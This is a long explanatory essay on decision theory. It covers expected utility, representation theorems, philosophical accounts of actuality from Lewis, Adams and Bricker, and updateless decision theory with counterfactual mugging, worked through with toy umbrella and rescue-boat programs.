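# What the real world means for an agent's preferences in decision theory

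## Background: worlds, preferences and agents as algorithms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. The usual method is to list the ways the world might be, work out how well each available act would turn out in each of them, and combine the results to rank the acts. People ordinarily assume that only one of these possible worlds is real, and that the others matter only because the agent cannot tell which one it is in. Some decision theorists doubt that the theory needs this assumption. Their doubt is easiest to understand when the agent is a computer program, because the same program can run in many places at once.

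### One program in two kinds of weather

Suppose a program has to decide whether the robot it controls will carry an umbrella on a long walk. The program runs in two worlds that are identical except that it is raining in one and dry in the other. Since its inputs so far are the same in both worlds, it gives the same answer.

Each of these is a *possible world*, a complete way things could be, specified in every detail that matters to the agent. Taking the umbrella and leaving it are *acts*. What comes of an act in a world is an *outcome*: the robot ends up dry but encumbered, or wet, or dry with its arms free. Ranking the acts takes two kinds of number. The weight p(w) is usually read as the probability that world w is the real one, and the weights of all the worlds add up to 1. The utility u(a, w) measures how strongly the agent prefers the outcome that act a has in world w. The *expected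 utility* of an act is the weighted average of its utilities:

EU(a) = Σ_w p(w) · u(a, w)

The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through an umbrella choice with these numbers:

| Act | Rain (p = 0.6) | Dry (p = 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
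| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella therefore has the higher expected utility. This result depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. If being dry but encumbered is instead worth 4, being wet 2 and being dry and free 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Doubling every utility or adding 7 to each changes only the unit or the zero point, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

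Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so the formula can use the same weights for both acts. Whether it should do so is disputed in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is 90% accurate puts $1 million in the closed box if she expects the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expects the agent to take both. Causal decision theorists keep the weights fixed and take both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Evidential decision theorists weight each state by its probability given the act, and take only the closed box because an agent who does so will probably find $1 million in it.

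### Updating, and choosing a policy in advance

Now suppose the program reads a forecast before it chooses, and the forecast is right 80% of the time in both rain and dry weather. There are then four possible worlds. Rain with a "rain" forecast has weight 0.48, rain with a "dry" forecast 0.12, dry weather with a "rain" forecast 0.08, and dry weather with a "dry" forecast 0.32.

The textbook way to learn from the forecast is *conditionalisation*, or updating. The agent discards the worlds that the observation rules out and scales up the remaining weights until they add up to 1. After a "dry" forecast, the chance of rain falls to 0.12/0.44, about 0.27, and leaving the umbrella is worth about 7.3, against 5 for taking it. After a "rain" forecast, the chance of rain rises to about 0.86, and leaving the umbrella is worth only 1.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)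 reports an argument by Brian Skyrms for updating this way: an agent who plans to learn by some other rule will, in certain contrived sequences of choices, pick a strategy that is sure to leave it worse off than another available strategy.

The program could instead decide in advance what to do for each possible forecast. A *policy* is a function from observations to acts, and here there are four. The best policy by the original weights is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is "rain". The program would act the same way if it waited for the forecast and updated on it, and the two procedures agree in ordinary cases.

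They differ if what happens in one world depends on what the program would do in another. For example, a sponsor could respond to every "dry" forecast by running a copy of the program with a "rain" forecast and paying the robot a bonus worth 10 units of utility if the copy leaves the umbrella behind.

| Policy | Expected utility | With the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Take it only on a "rain" forecast | 6.0 | 6.0 |
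| Take it only on a "dry" forecast | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Never take it | 4.0 | 8.4 |

A program that updates on a "rain" forecast discards every world in which the sponsor pays. It then takes the umbrella, because taking it is worth 5 and going without is worth 1.4. Such programs average 6.0. A program that picks the best policy in advance never carries an umbrella and averages 8.4, but when the forecast is "rain" it usually gets soaked for a bonus that is paid only in other worlds.

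The two can be reconciled by saying that they answer different questions, one about the best act and the other about the best policy. Abram Demski's essay *coherent care* describes this reconciliation and rejects it, partly by arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice should not set some of them against others. Demski also concedes a drawback of choosing policies. An agent who updates needs only its present beliefs, while an agent who chooses policies needs starting weights from before it saw anything. It is unclear what those weights should be for a real agent, for instance which mathematical truths they should already include.

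Philosophers have a related idea, *resolute choice*, in which an agent sticks to the plan it first judged best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about it. If an agent prefers, all things considered, to take the umbrella but leaves it behind, it seems not to have that preference. And if it values keeping to its plans, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes. This objection is weaker if the program still cares, after reading "rain", about the worlds with a "dry" forecast, because it then prefers to leave the umbrella.

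### What representation theorems show

So far we have taken p and u as given. A *representation theorem* derives them from preferences. If an agent's preferences among options satisfy the theorem's axioms, then for some p and u, the agent ranks the options by expected utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known early version in 1944, for lotteries with stated chances. Their agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are never circular. If it ranks B between A and C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Under the last axiom, *independence*, mixing two lotteries with the same chance of some third prize never changes which one the agent prefers.

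Leonard Savage's 1954 theory dropped the stated chances. His acts are functions from states of the world to consequences. Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that these states correspond to what other systems call possible worlds. Savage infers beliefs from preferences between bets. For example, an agent who would rather stake a prize on rain than the same prize on dry weather considers rain more likely. From enough such preferences, he derives exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its unit and zero point.

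This uniqueness depends on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in whichever world it occurs. Without it, different pairs of p and u can fit the same preferences. Suppose we give rain and dry weather in the first table a weight of 0.5 each, then multiply the utilities by 1.2 in the rainy world and by 0.8 in the dry one. Taking the umbrella now scores 6 in rain and 4 in dry weather, and leaving it scores 0 and 8. The expected utilities are still 5 and 4. Preferences alone cannot distinguish an agent who thinks rain more likely from one who cares more about what happens when it rains. A later theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey requires less of the agent and has a similar limit. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences and disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

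Savage's stronger result places some odd demands on the agent. It must have preferences about acts that produce the same consequence in every state, including one that brings total bliss to everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

What the theorems establish is also disputed. An agent whose choices fit the formula need not have those probabilities and utilities in its head, and the same choices will fit other formulas too. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, finds it unsatisfying to derive probabilities and utilities from preferences, because a mere summary of an agent's preferences can hardly guide them. Easwaran's theory starts from probabilities and utilities instead.

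Independence is the axiom with the most famous counterexample, due to Maurice Allais. Many people would take $2,400 for certain over a draw in which 33 tickets in 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch, and prefer 33 chances in 100 at $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 at $2,400. Independence forbids the switch, because the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same. The dispute is over whether an agent may let the value of a result in one world depend on what happens in the others. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable, and connects this point with research on updateless decision theory, the policy-minded approach that Demski defends. Some earlier critics of the axiom had turned to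 resolute choice to protect such agents from abandoning their own plans at a loss.

### Where the real world enters

The real world enters expected utility theory through the interpretation of the probability p, not as a term in the formula. On the usual reading of Savage's theorem, p measures how confident an agent is that each state is the actual one. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory* explains that an agent who knows the true state picks the option that is best in it, while an agent who doesn't must judge how probable it is that each state is the true one. The real world is the true state, unknown to the agent, which determines what the agent gets from its choice.

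Whether a world is actual makes no difference to the umbrella program's calculation. In both the rainy world and the dry world, the program compares 5 with 4 and takes the umbrella. Labeling one of the worlds "actual" would change neither sum if the program could not read the label. On the ordinary view, one of the two runs is only hypothetical, though the meaning of "actual" is disputed.

### The agent as an algorithm

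Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) considers decisions from the program's point of view. Let S be the agent's algorithm. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, which is the decision. The immediate mathematical consequence of returning Y is that every program that calls S with input X gets Y back and continues from there. Other consequences follow by *logical dependence*, in which the output of one computation determines facts about another, with no causal link needed. If S′ is different code that always gives the same output as S, then S′ also returns Y on X, however far apart the machines running them are.

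Dai treats the physical universe the same way, as a program that runs S as a subroutine or, more generally, as a mathematical object that contains S. An *embedding* is any place where the agent's algorithm occurs, such as a body, a simulation or a subroutine. The umbrella program's embeddings include the robot's controller in the rainy world, the controller in the dry world and the sponsor's test copy, which has no robot or weather. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses "embedded" in a related sense, for an agent that is part of its environment and must reason about itself as one more physical system made of parts. The paper surveys the obstacles to formal theories of such agents.

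Dai's rule later took the name *updateless decision theory* (UDT). The designer gives S a list of programs P1, P2, P3, … that it cares about, some of which call S, and a utility function U on lists of the form ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is an execution history of P1 (a record of how it runs), E2 one of P2, and so on. When S receives X, it considers each output Y it could return and forms a probability distribution P_Y over how all the programs would then run. It returns the Y for which this sum, taken over all the lists of histories, is largest:

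Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

Here, P_Y expresses uncertainty about mathematics, specifically about what certain programs do when S returns Y. Savage's idealised person would have no such uncertainty because, as Gaifman and Liu observe, Savage's assumptions imply that this person knows the answer to every decidable mathematical question. The 0.6 probability of rain is now part of U, as part of what the agent prefers.

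With the sponsor included, the umbrella program has preferences about four programs, one for each combination of weather and forecast, and U adds up their utilities with the weights 0.48, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.32. Suppose S receives the forecast "rain". Returning "take" contributes 0.56 × 5 = 2.8. Returning "leave" contributes 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 in the worlds with that forecast and 0.44 × 10 = 4.4 through the sponsor, for a total of 5.2, so S leaves the umbrella. S does this without setting any weight to zero and rescaling the rest. Without the sponsor, nothing in the "dry" forecast worlds would depend on what S does with a "rain" forecast, so S could ignore those worlds. It would then compare 2.8 with 0.8 and take the umbrella, as it would if it updated.

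Dai defines U over whole lists of histories, so it need not be a weighted sum. An agent could want its robot to stay dry in at least one world and not care whether it stays dry in any others, which a sum with a separate term for each world cannot express. The 2009 rule chooses its output for one input at a time, while *coherent care* describes UDT as choosing the whole function from observations to actions. Dai also left open how S should form beliefs about mathematics it cannot work out, and how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs without distorting them.

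The list of programs could be very long. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. A mathematical structure is a set of abstract entities with relations among them. Tegmark later named this collection of worlds the Level IV multiverse, and in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) he suggested narrowing it to the computable structures. Dai recommends the full collection as the default setting for a general decision theory, so an agent would have preferences over all of mathematics.

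Specifying what an agent cares about therefore involves several choices. The first is whether to mark one world as actual, and if so, what learning about that world should change. Since S may occur in many places, the specification must also say which occurrences count. It must say what the preferences are about, such as physical worlds, programs or mathematical structures, and give each world or structure a weight. The agent must still be able to learn from evidence, and it takes some checking to see that a rule with no updating step allows this.

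## Deciding whether to mark one world as actual

Someone describing the umbrella program's preferences could list the four combinations of weather and forecast and give each a weight. They could also specify that exactly one of the four is actual and that only what happens in that one matters. Whether this addition makes any difference depends on what "actual" means. Some philosophers think it refers to the speaker's own world, as "here" refers to the speaker's location. Others think it refers to a status that only our world has, regardless of who is speaking.

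### "Actual" as a word like "here"

In *Anselm and Actuality* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that "actual" is an *indexical*, a word whose reference depends on the circumstances in which someone uses it. "Here" refers to the speaker's place, "present" to the time of speaking, and "actual" to the world in which it is said. The meaning of "actual" is the same in every world, just as "today" keeps its meaning at midnight but refers to a new day. If the umbrella program prints "the actual weather" in both of its worlds, one printout refers to rain and the other to dry weather.

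So people in every world can truly call their own world actual, but nobody can truly say that all worlds are actual, for the same reason that nobody can truly say that all times are present. Lewis was criticising a version of Anselm's argument for the existence of God. He thought it relied on our world being special because it alone is actual, and therefore a fitting home for the greatest conceivable being. He compared this to boasting of living at a unique moment in history, the present.

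Lewis also held *modal realism*, the view that other possible worlds exist just as ours does. On this view they are concrete, with people and weather in them, but have no connection to us in space, time or causation. Stalnaker, in *Possible Worlds*, separates the indexical analysis of "actual" from the thesis that these worlds exist. Someone could agree that "actual" works like "here" and still think that only one world exists. *Lewis' Indexical Argument for World-Relative Actuality* disputes the inference from how the word works to the conclusion that worlds are actual only relative to their inhabitants. Lewis also argued for that conclusion by claiming that his theory as a whole gives a better account of possibility, causation and several other notions than its rivals do.

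### "Actual" as a special status

Robert Adams found the indexical account very implausible in *Theories of Actuality* (1974). We ordinarily think Henry Kissinger is more real than the Wizard of Oz, and we don't mean only that Kissinger is related to us differently.

Adams also had an objection about prediction. Suppose he writes "Actually, men will land on Mars by 2100." Many possible worlds share our world's entire history up to that moment, but the landing happens in only some of them. If the same act of writing occurs in all these worlds, the prediction is true in some and false in others, and nothing about Adams at the time determines which world he has to be right about. Lewis can avoid this by denying that anything occurs in more than one world. Each world then has its own writer and its own prediction, and the writers are only *counterparts*, people who closely resemble one another.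 Adams thought this was not how we see ourselves, because when we wonder what we will do tomorrow, we have in mind one person with several possible futures.

The objection is a particular problem when the agent is a program, because the same code with the same input prints the same prediction whether or not it is about to rain in its world.

But it is also hard to say how one world could simply be actual. Presumably other worlds could have been actual. If this means that each world is actual according to itself, then ours is not special in being actual. If instead one world is actual according to all of them, no other world could have been actual, and everything that happens had to happen.

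Adams avoids this dilemma by starting from the world we live in and treating talk of other worlds as a way of talking about it. He defines a *world-story* as a set of propositions that could all be true together and that includes, for every proposition, either it or its denial. To say that something happens in some possible world is to say that some world-story includes the proposition that it happens. The actual world is the one whose story contains only truths, so "in the actual world, it is raining" means that it is true that it is raining. The theory needs enough propositions to describe every world completely, and Adams leaves open what propositions are.

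Phillip Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, takes the unusual position of accepting Lewis's concrete worlds while holding that there is an absolute difference between the actual and the merely possible. *Might I have been non-actual?* argues that anyone who believes in concrete worlds should be an indexicalist, and that absolute actuality suits people who, like Adams, construct their worlds out of something else. Bricker answers the dilemma by separating what is true *at* a world from what is true *of* it. Every world represents itself as actual, which is enough to make it true that each could have been actual, but only some worlds are in fact actual. Ours is, and Bricker leaves open whether any others are.

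### How anyone could know that they are actual

Lewis thought the best evidence for the indexical account was that it explains why it is absurd to doubt one's own actuality. If actuality is an absolute status, the doubt is harder to dismiss. Applied to a woman called Ann, the argument that Bricker sets out goes like this:

1. Other possible worlds contain people whose experience and other evidence exactly match Ann's.
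2. Actuality is an absolute property that Ann has and some of these people lack.
3. So none of Ann's evidence rules out that she is merely possible.
4. So Ann does not know that she is actual.

Ann's merely possible doubles can point to whatever she points to as proof that she is actual. Merely possible dollars buy merely possible bread, as Lewis observed, and merely possible philosophers are just as sure that they are actual. Lewis later added, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), that it would be remarkable luck if ours were the world with the special status. Bricker thinks luck is irrelevant, because one merely possible double is enough to raise the doubt about whether Ann is actual.

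Bricker explains why we cannot treat doubts about whether Ann is actual like other sceptical puzzles. Ann cannot prove that she is not a brain in a vat, but in everyday life she can properly ignore the possibility. To protect her everyday knowledge that she is actual in the same way, we would have to ignore all of her merely possible doubles, who also represent the ways she could be wrong about everything else. If only one world is actual and Ann may ignore the people in all the others, she knows every fact about her world, including whether it will rain next month.

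Lewis rejects the claim that actuality is an absolute property. On his view, Ann knows that she is actual in the way she knows that she is here. Adams rejects the claim that merely possible people exist alongside us. On his view, Ann having a headache in another possible world means that the proposition that she has one belongs to a certain set of propositions. Someone with a headache is unlikely to confuse having it with a proposition belonging to a set. This answer works as long as possible worlds are nothing more than such sets.

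Bricker believes both in the doubles and in the absolute property, so he needs a different reply. He distinguishes a concept from the property it picks out. Our concept of water is roughly that of the stuff around us that falls as rain and fills the rivers. On a planet where some other liquid did this, people with the same concept would refer to that liquid. What the concept picks out depends on who is using it, but being made of H₂O is not relative to anyone. Bricker thinks "actual" is similar. Part of the concept is that I am actual, along with anything of the same fundamental kind as me. Ann therefore cannot be wrong when she calls herself actual, although the property she ascribes to herself is absolute.

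Her merely possible double says the same words. On one version of Bricker's theory, the double's word "actual" refers to the double's own kind, so she speaks truly as well, and Ann may learn very little by knowing that she is actual. On the version Bricker prefers, merely possible things have no kind in common, so the double's word refers to nothing and she is mistaken. Ann then knows something substantial that her double doesn't, even though the two have the same evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning. Bricker calls this *epistemic chauvinism* and accepts it, partly because he thinks he needs it anyway, since he claims to know that no contradiction is true but grants that some philosophers who disagree may share his concepts and reason consistently.

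Chauvinism about the actual world doesn't help someone designing an agent. If we add a subroutine to the umbrella program that checks whether the program is actual, the subroutine is just more code running on the same input, so it returns the same answer in both worlds. If Bricker is right, the answer "yes" might be knowledge in one world and an error in the other, but the robot does the same thing in both. Bricker grants something close to this. He says that when we make decisions, we consider every possible world as if it were actual. Suppose you ask whether you would have been better off doing something else. It would be absurd to reply that you would have been much worse off because you would have been merely possible.

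### If every world is real, why prevent harm?

Being actual might give a world a special status that affects what an agent should care about, even if no agent can detect it. Adams pointed out that the sorrows of fictional characters may move us, but we don't believe it is bad that evils occur in non-actual worlds. On Lewis's view, those worlds contain evils as real as ours. Adams asked what would then be wrong with bringing about an evil, since it will occur in some other world anyway if it doesn't occur in this one.

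Suppose that everything that could happen does happen in some world, and that a woman, Roz, can easily row out and save a drowning child. If she saves the child, a counterpart of hers in another world lets a child drown, and if she walks on, a counterpart makes the rescue. All the worlds together contain the same rescues and drownings either way, so an agent who ranks acts by the total good in all worlds has no reason to prefer saving the child to walking on.

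Lewis replied in "A Road to Indifference?", a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds*. Cresswell (2005) quotes the main passages in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*. Lewis says that these wants are about oneself. Roz wants not to be someone who lets a child drown. Wanting fewer drownings in the whole system of worlds would be futile, because the system could not have been different. Evils in other worlds are not her evils. Cresswell compares her to someone who wants to win a lottery and takes no comfort in knowing that somebody will, but finds this a strange thing to say about morality. People who respond to poverty abroad by saying that we are responsible only for our own are taking a moral position that others reject.

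Lewis conceded that his reply may leave a problem for the purest utilitarians, who want to maximise the total good no matter where it falls or who receives it (quoted in Hill 2022, *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*).

In 2003 Mark Heller renewed the objection with a case, retold by Cresswell, that doesn't start from utilitarianism. Roz is on Earth and Lisa is on a distant planet, each beside a drowning child whom nobody else can save. Each woman's decision whether to rescue the child depends on the spin of an electron in her brain, and a law of physics guarantees that the two electrons always have opposite spins. So exactly one child will be saved, whatever Roz chooses. Heller thinks that if Roz knows this, she may have no clear obligation to save the child in front of her. He argues that modal realism puts everyone in this position all the time. Since Roz obviously must save the child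 in the ordinary case, he concludes that modal realism is false.

Cresswell answers that Heller has described a remote part of the actual world, not another possible world. For a modal realist, "my counterpart saves the child" means only "I might have saved the child". This doesn't excuse Roz, because nobody could blame her for failing to save the child unless she could have done so.

This seems a fair defence of Lewis's theory of possibility, but it is less helpful to an agent with impartial preferences. Such an agent wants to know whether people in other worlds can drown, and Lewis says they can. Calling their drowning a mere possibility for us doesn't make it less bad for them. Cresswell also concedes that it may be hard to see whether Lewis can distinguish other possible worlds from disconnected parts of the actual one.

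Hill has a reply that is open to impartial agents too. If modal realism is true, Hill argues, Roz is in a variant of Newcomb's problem, with her counterpart's choice in place of the contents of the closed box:

| | Counterpart saves | Counterpart lets the child die |
|---|---|---|
| Roz saves | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| Roz lets the child die | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

Roz has no causal influence on her counterpart. Whatever the counterpart does, one more child lives if Roz acts. A causal decision theorist, as Lewis was, should therefore save the child. An evidential decision theorist should be indifferent, since saving the child is conclusive evidence that the counterpart does not. Hill is undecided between the two theories.

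Two of the four cells cannot happen, because if the counterpart always does the opposite, exactly one child lives. But Hill still needs it to be true that if Roz were to save the child, her counterpart would do whatever the counterpart was going to do anyway. This is false on Lewis's own theory of such statements, because no possible world contains the whole collection of worlds. Hill repairs this by adding *impossible worlds*, descriptions of ways things could not be, together with rules for how similar these are to the actual world. Someone who already accepts causal decision theory may find this addition acceptable. Others could take it as a sign that the argument for saving the child has become much less certain than the obligation to save her.

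Lewis's own reply therefore works for an agent that cares equally about everyone in its own world and about nobody elsewhere, but not for an agent that is impartial across worlds. Since "its own world" is an indexical mark, the first agent has marked a world as actual in Lewis's sense. An agent that counts every world needs its choice to make some difference to the whole collection of worlds.

A program's choice can do so, because its copies don't behave like Heller's Lisa. Suppose program S controls a rescue boat in worlds A and B, with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and receives the same input in both. In world C, with weight 0.2, a different program always leaves the boat moored. Returning "launch" saves children in worlds with a total weight of 0.8, while returning "stay" saves none. S cannot launch in A and stay in B. A counterpart that did the opposite would have to be a different program or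 a malfunctioning machine, and S's rescue would not bring either into existence.

The weights are essential here. If the collection contains every possible history, then it contains one in which the child in world A drowns, whatever S returns, because some other program produces that history. The list of histories that occur somewhere would therefore be the same for both outputs, and an agent that cared only about that list would again have no answer to Adams's question.

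### What an algorithm can care about

In a 2010 online discussion of updateless decision theory, Vladimir Nesov and Tyrrell McAllister disagreed about whether an algorithm can care about the actual world. McAllister had suggested that an updateless agent could be read as caring only about the actual world, which was one of three readings under discussion. Nesov objected that a decision-making algorithm can care only about things accessible in its mind, and that the actual world is not among them. He argued that the algorithm can use a description of possible worlds to interpret its observations, but has no use for the further idea that one of these worlds is actual.

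McAllister replied that an agent, like the universe, is an implementation of an algorithm running somewhere, not just the abstract algorithm, and that some algorithms never run. McAllister presented this as a familiar position without trying to defend it, and the two did not reach agreement.

Nesov is right about what the algorithm computes. Its output depends on its code and input, which can be the same whether or not the surrounding world is actual. No step in the calculation can depend on whether the world is actual, so a subroutine for detecting actuality would be useless. But to conclude that an algorithm cannot *care* about the actual world, we must also assume that an agent can care only about the things it computes with.

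That premise is false of people. A parent who has permanently lost contact with a grown child has only memories and guesses to go on, but can still want the child to flourish, and would turn down a drug that merely produced the belief that the child was flourishing. Whether the parent gets what they want depends on how the child's life goes, which the parent's thoughts don't determine. Bricker's distinction between concepts and properties allows for this, since people with the same concept of water can be referring to different liquids. Likewise, the umbrella program may store the same record of "the weather outside" in both worlds, but the record refers to rain in one and to dry weather in the other.

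The premise would also rule out caring about possible worlds, which Nesov needs to allow. An algorithm has only descriptions of possible worlds, just as it has only descriptions of the actual one. If a description is enough for it to care about a possible world, it is hard to see why one would not be enough for the actual world. The algorithm does not need a concept of actuality either, because on Adams's theory, wanting the robot to stay dry in the actual world is just wanting it to stay dry.

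The parent's thoughts are about one particular child because of their shared past, but the program's record is about one particular world because the program is running there. If only one of the two worlds exists, as McAllister's picture allows, there is one run and one robot for the preference to be about. If both exist, there are two runs that refer to two different robots, and a single algorithm whose output decides what both of them do. If we think of the agent as the run, we can say that it cares about its own robot, but if we think of it as the algorithm, we can't pick out a single robot, which may be what Nesov had in mind.

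McAllister's picture also answers the sceptic the same way Adams's does. An algorithm that never runs is only a description, so it contains nobody who mistakenly believes they are running. This answer assumes that a structure must be physically realised to contain an agent, which some decision theorists deny.

Marking one world as actual doesn't change the umbrella calculation, whether the designer reads the weights as probabilities or as degrees of caring, but it does change which preferences make sense. The earlier agent wants its robot to stay dry in at least one world. If both the rainy world and the dry one are real, it can leave the umbrella at home and be certain of getting what it wants, because the robot in the dry world will stay dry. If only one is real and the agent cares only about that one, leaving the umbrella gives it only a 0.4 chance, because a dry robot in the other world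 doesn't count. An agent that cares only about the actual world and accepts the independence axiom has to value each world separately and add up the results by weight. An agent that marks no world as actual can also have preferences about the combination of worlds, such as wanting them to turn out differently from one another.

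## Deciding what learning about the actual world should change

An agent usually learns something about its own world before it acts. The umbrella program, for example, reads a forecast. Everyone agrees that its choice may depend on what it reads, but they disagree about whether reading "rain" should also make the program care less about the worlds where the forecast was "dry". Conditionalisation reduces its concern for those worlds to zero, while updateless decision theory leaves it unchanged.

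### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, the two rules disagree about whether to hand over $100. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this and trusts Omega. The coin has landed heads, so paying will earn the agent nothing in the world it observes.

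In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models the case as a short program that starts the agent's balance at $100. If the coin is heads, the program runs the agent's algorithm S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin is tails, the program instead runs Omega's predictor to work out what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100".

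| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If utility equals dollars, S does better on average by paying. An agent that has conditionalised on heads no longer considers the payoffs for tails. It refuses because paying would leave it with $0 and refusing leaves it with $100. Omega can foresee this, so such agents finish with $100 whichever way the coin lands.

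Dai allows for an imperfect predictor, requiring only that returning "give $100" makes a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With these sums, the increase must be more than one percentage point, because an extra 1% chance of $10,000 on tails balances the certain loss of $100 on heads.

### How much more the observed world can count

There are positions between counting both worlds equally and ignoring one of them. Suppose that after seeing heads, the agent gives the heads world a weight of w and the tails world 1 − w. Paying loses $100 in the first and gains $10,000 in the second, so the agent pays if

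10,000(1 − w) > 100w

which holds when w is below about 0.990. The agent can care far more about the world it observes than about the other one and still pay.

The agent's extra concern for the observed world may be easier to think of as a factor k, by which the agent multiplies the weight of every world that fits its observations. If k is 1, the agent has no extra concern. Conditionalisation is the limit as k grows without bound. In Dai's example, the agent pays if k is below 100. The threshold is lower for the umbrella program, whose sponsor is less generous. After a "rain" forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 2.8k and leaving it is worth 0.8k + 4.4, so the program leaves it only if k is below 2.2.

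"Caring more about the actual world" can therefore have a precise meaning, and the agent can foresee that it will be worse off on average for doing so. Take an agent with k = 3, and let Omega ask for $100 on heads against a prize of $200 on tails. Before the toss, the agent weights heads and tails equally and wants to be the kind of agent that pays, which gains it $50 on average. After heads, it weights the $100 loss three times as heavily as the $200 prize, so it refuses. Before the toss, it would pay up to $50 to bind itself to paying. Such a reversal is possible for every k above 1, since Omega can always offer a prize worth between 1 and k times the price.

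An agent with k = 1 never faces this conflict, which is a reason for a designer to choose k = 1, or for an agent to bind itself while it still can. This reason is weaker for an agent that already has the extra concern, because the argument shows that its present preferences differ from its earlier ones but not why the earlier ones should take priority.

### Reasons to pay after seeing heads

The forum post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers this problem for people who were not born updateless. One motivation is commitment, since an agent that expects to meet problems like Omega's does better, by its present standards, if it now adopts a general policy of acting in the ways it would have wanted to commit to. This doesn't give an agent a reason to pay if it meets Omega before adopting the policy.

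Even after an agent commits itself, whether it pays Omega can depend on the decision theory it started with. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the agent made the commitment. An agent that started with causal decision theory will refuse to pay, because its commitment cannot have caused the prediction. An agent that started with evidential decision theory may pay, because its commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

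An agent might also pay because it cares about the tails world for its own sake. This motive can work even for an agent that never had a chance to commit itself. It does not work for an orthodox causal decision theorist, who ignores benefits that the payment does not cause.

It also seems not to extend to mathematical facts. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π in place of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. There is no possible world in which the digit is odd, and according to the post, intrinsic preferences about impossible worlds are nonsensical. An agent that chose its policy using the weights it had before it knew the digit would pay anyway. The post suggests that this could make sense because there may be other worlds where Omega bet on the opposite parity and the payout depends on the same algorithm. But many mathematical versions of the case will have no such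 worlds.

The agent might also pay because it suspects that it is Omega's simulation, in which case its answer determines whether the real agent gets $10,000. Whether this is a good reason to pay depends on which occurrences of an algorithm count as the agent. Finally, someone might accept updatelessness because they reject the alternatives, especially the theories of self-locating belief that updating agents seem to need. According to the post, most of the force of the case for UDT comes from this last argument, though the post leaves open whether those theories can be repaired.

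### Three readings of the agent that pays

A builder who will receive the agent's winnings has an obvious motive to design it to pay. In the 2010 discussion with Nesov, McAllister asked what the agent itself could be thinking when it hands over the money. He offered three interpretations, all for agents that value each world separately and take a weighted sum of those values.

The agent might regard all possible worlds as equally real. It then acts in all of them at once, and as far as their reality goes, the worlds differ only in weight. McAllister took this to be roughly Dai's view.

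An agent might know that one world is actual and the rest merely possible, but still care about each of them exactly as much as it did before it learned which world was actual. After losing $100, such an agent is glad that it received $10,000 in some merely possible world.

McAllister was most interested in a reading in which the agent cares only about the actual world and, within that world, only about whether its own act is right. The right act is the one that maximises a fixed function, which the builders wrote using the probabilities they had at the time. The agent believes the tails world is no longer possible, but it does not mind, because doing the right thing gives it everything it wants. McAllister concluded that nobody can truly mug such an agent. If Omega asked it to give up utility instead of dollars, it could not comply, because whatever it chose would turn out to have maximised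 its utility.

These agents all pay, so we cannot tell them apart by watching them. One participant in the discussion thought the first two differed only by a tag on one of the worlds, and wondered why an agent would bother to compute a tag that it ignored. But the π version of the mugging is a harder case for the agent that considers all its worlds equally real, because it must keep counting worlds it knows to be contradictory.

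The main objection to McAllister's preferred reading is that it fits any agent. We could also say that an agent that always takes the first option on the list cares only about doing what its rule calls right. McAllister replied that the reading was meant to make updateless agents easier to imagine, not to argue for their decision theory. We can understand most agents by asking what they expect to happen in the actual world and how much they would like it. This does not work for an agent that pays on heads, unless we say either that it still cares about worlds it knows are not actual or that it cares about something other than consequences. McAllister found the second option more natural because it lets us say that the agent learns which world is actual.

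I think the reply leaves a problem unsolved. This agent is as content after heads as after tails, and would be just as content if its builders had written a foolish function. The reading explains why the agent obeys, but only the builders have reasons for it to pay.

### Alice and Bob choose a city

An agent can pay Omega in counterfactual mugging and still rank its policies by ordinary expected utility. Paying can look like a violation of the independence axiom, because the agent would rather keep $100 than lose it, yet it prefers losing the money once a tails branch enters the mixture. But the axiom applies when two options are mixed with the same third prize, and here the tails branch is worth $10,100 if the agent's policy is to pay and $100 if its policy is to refuse.

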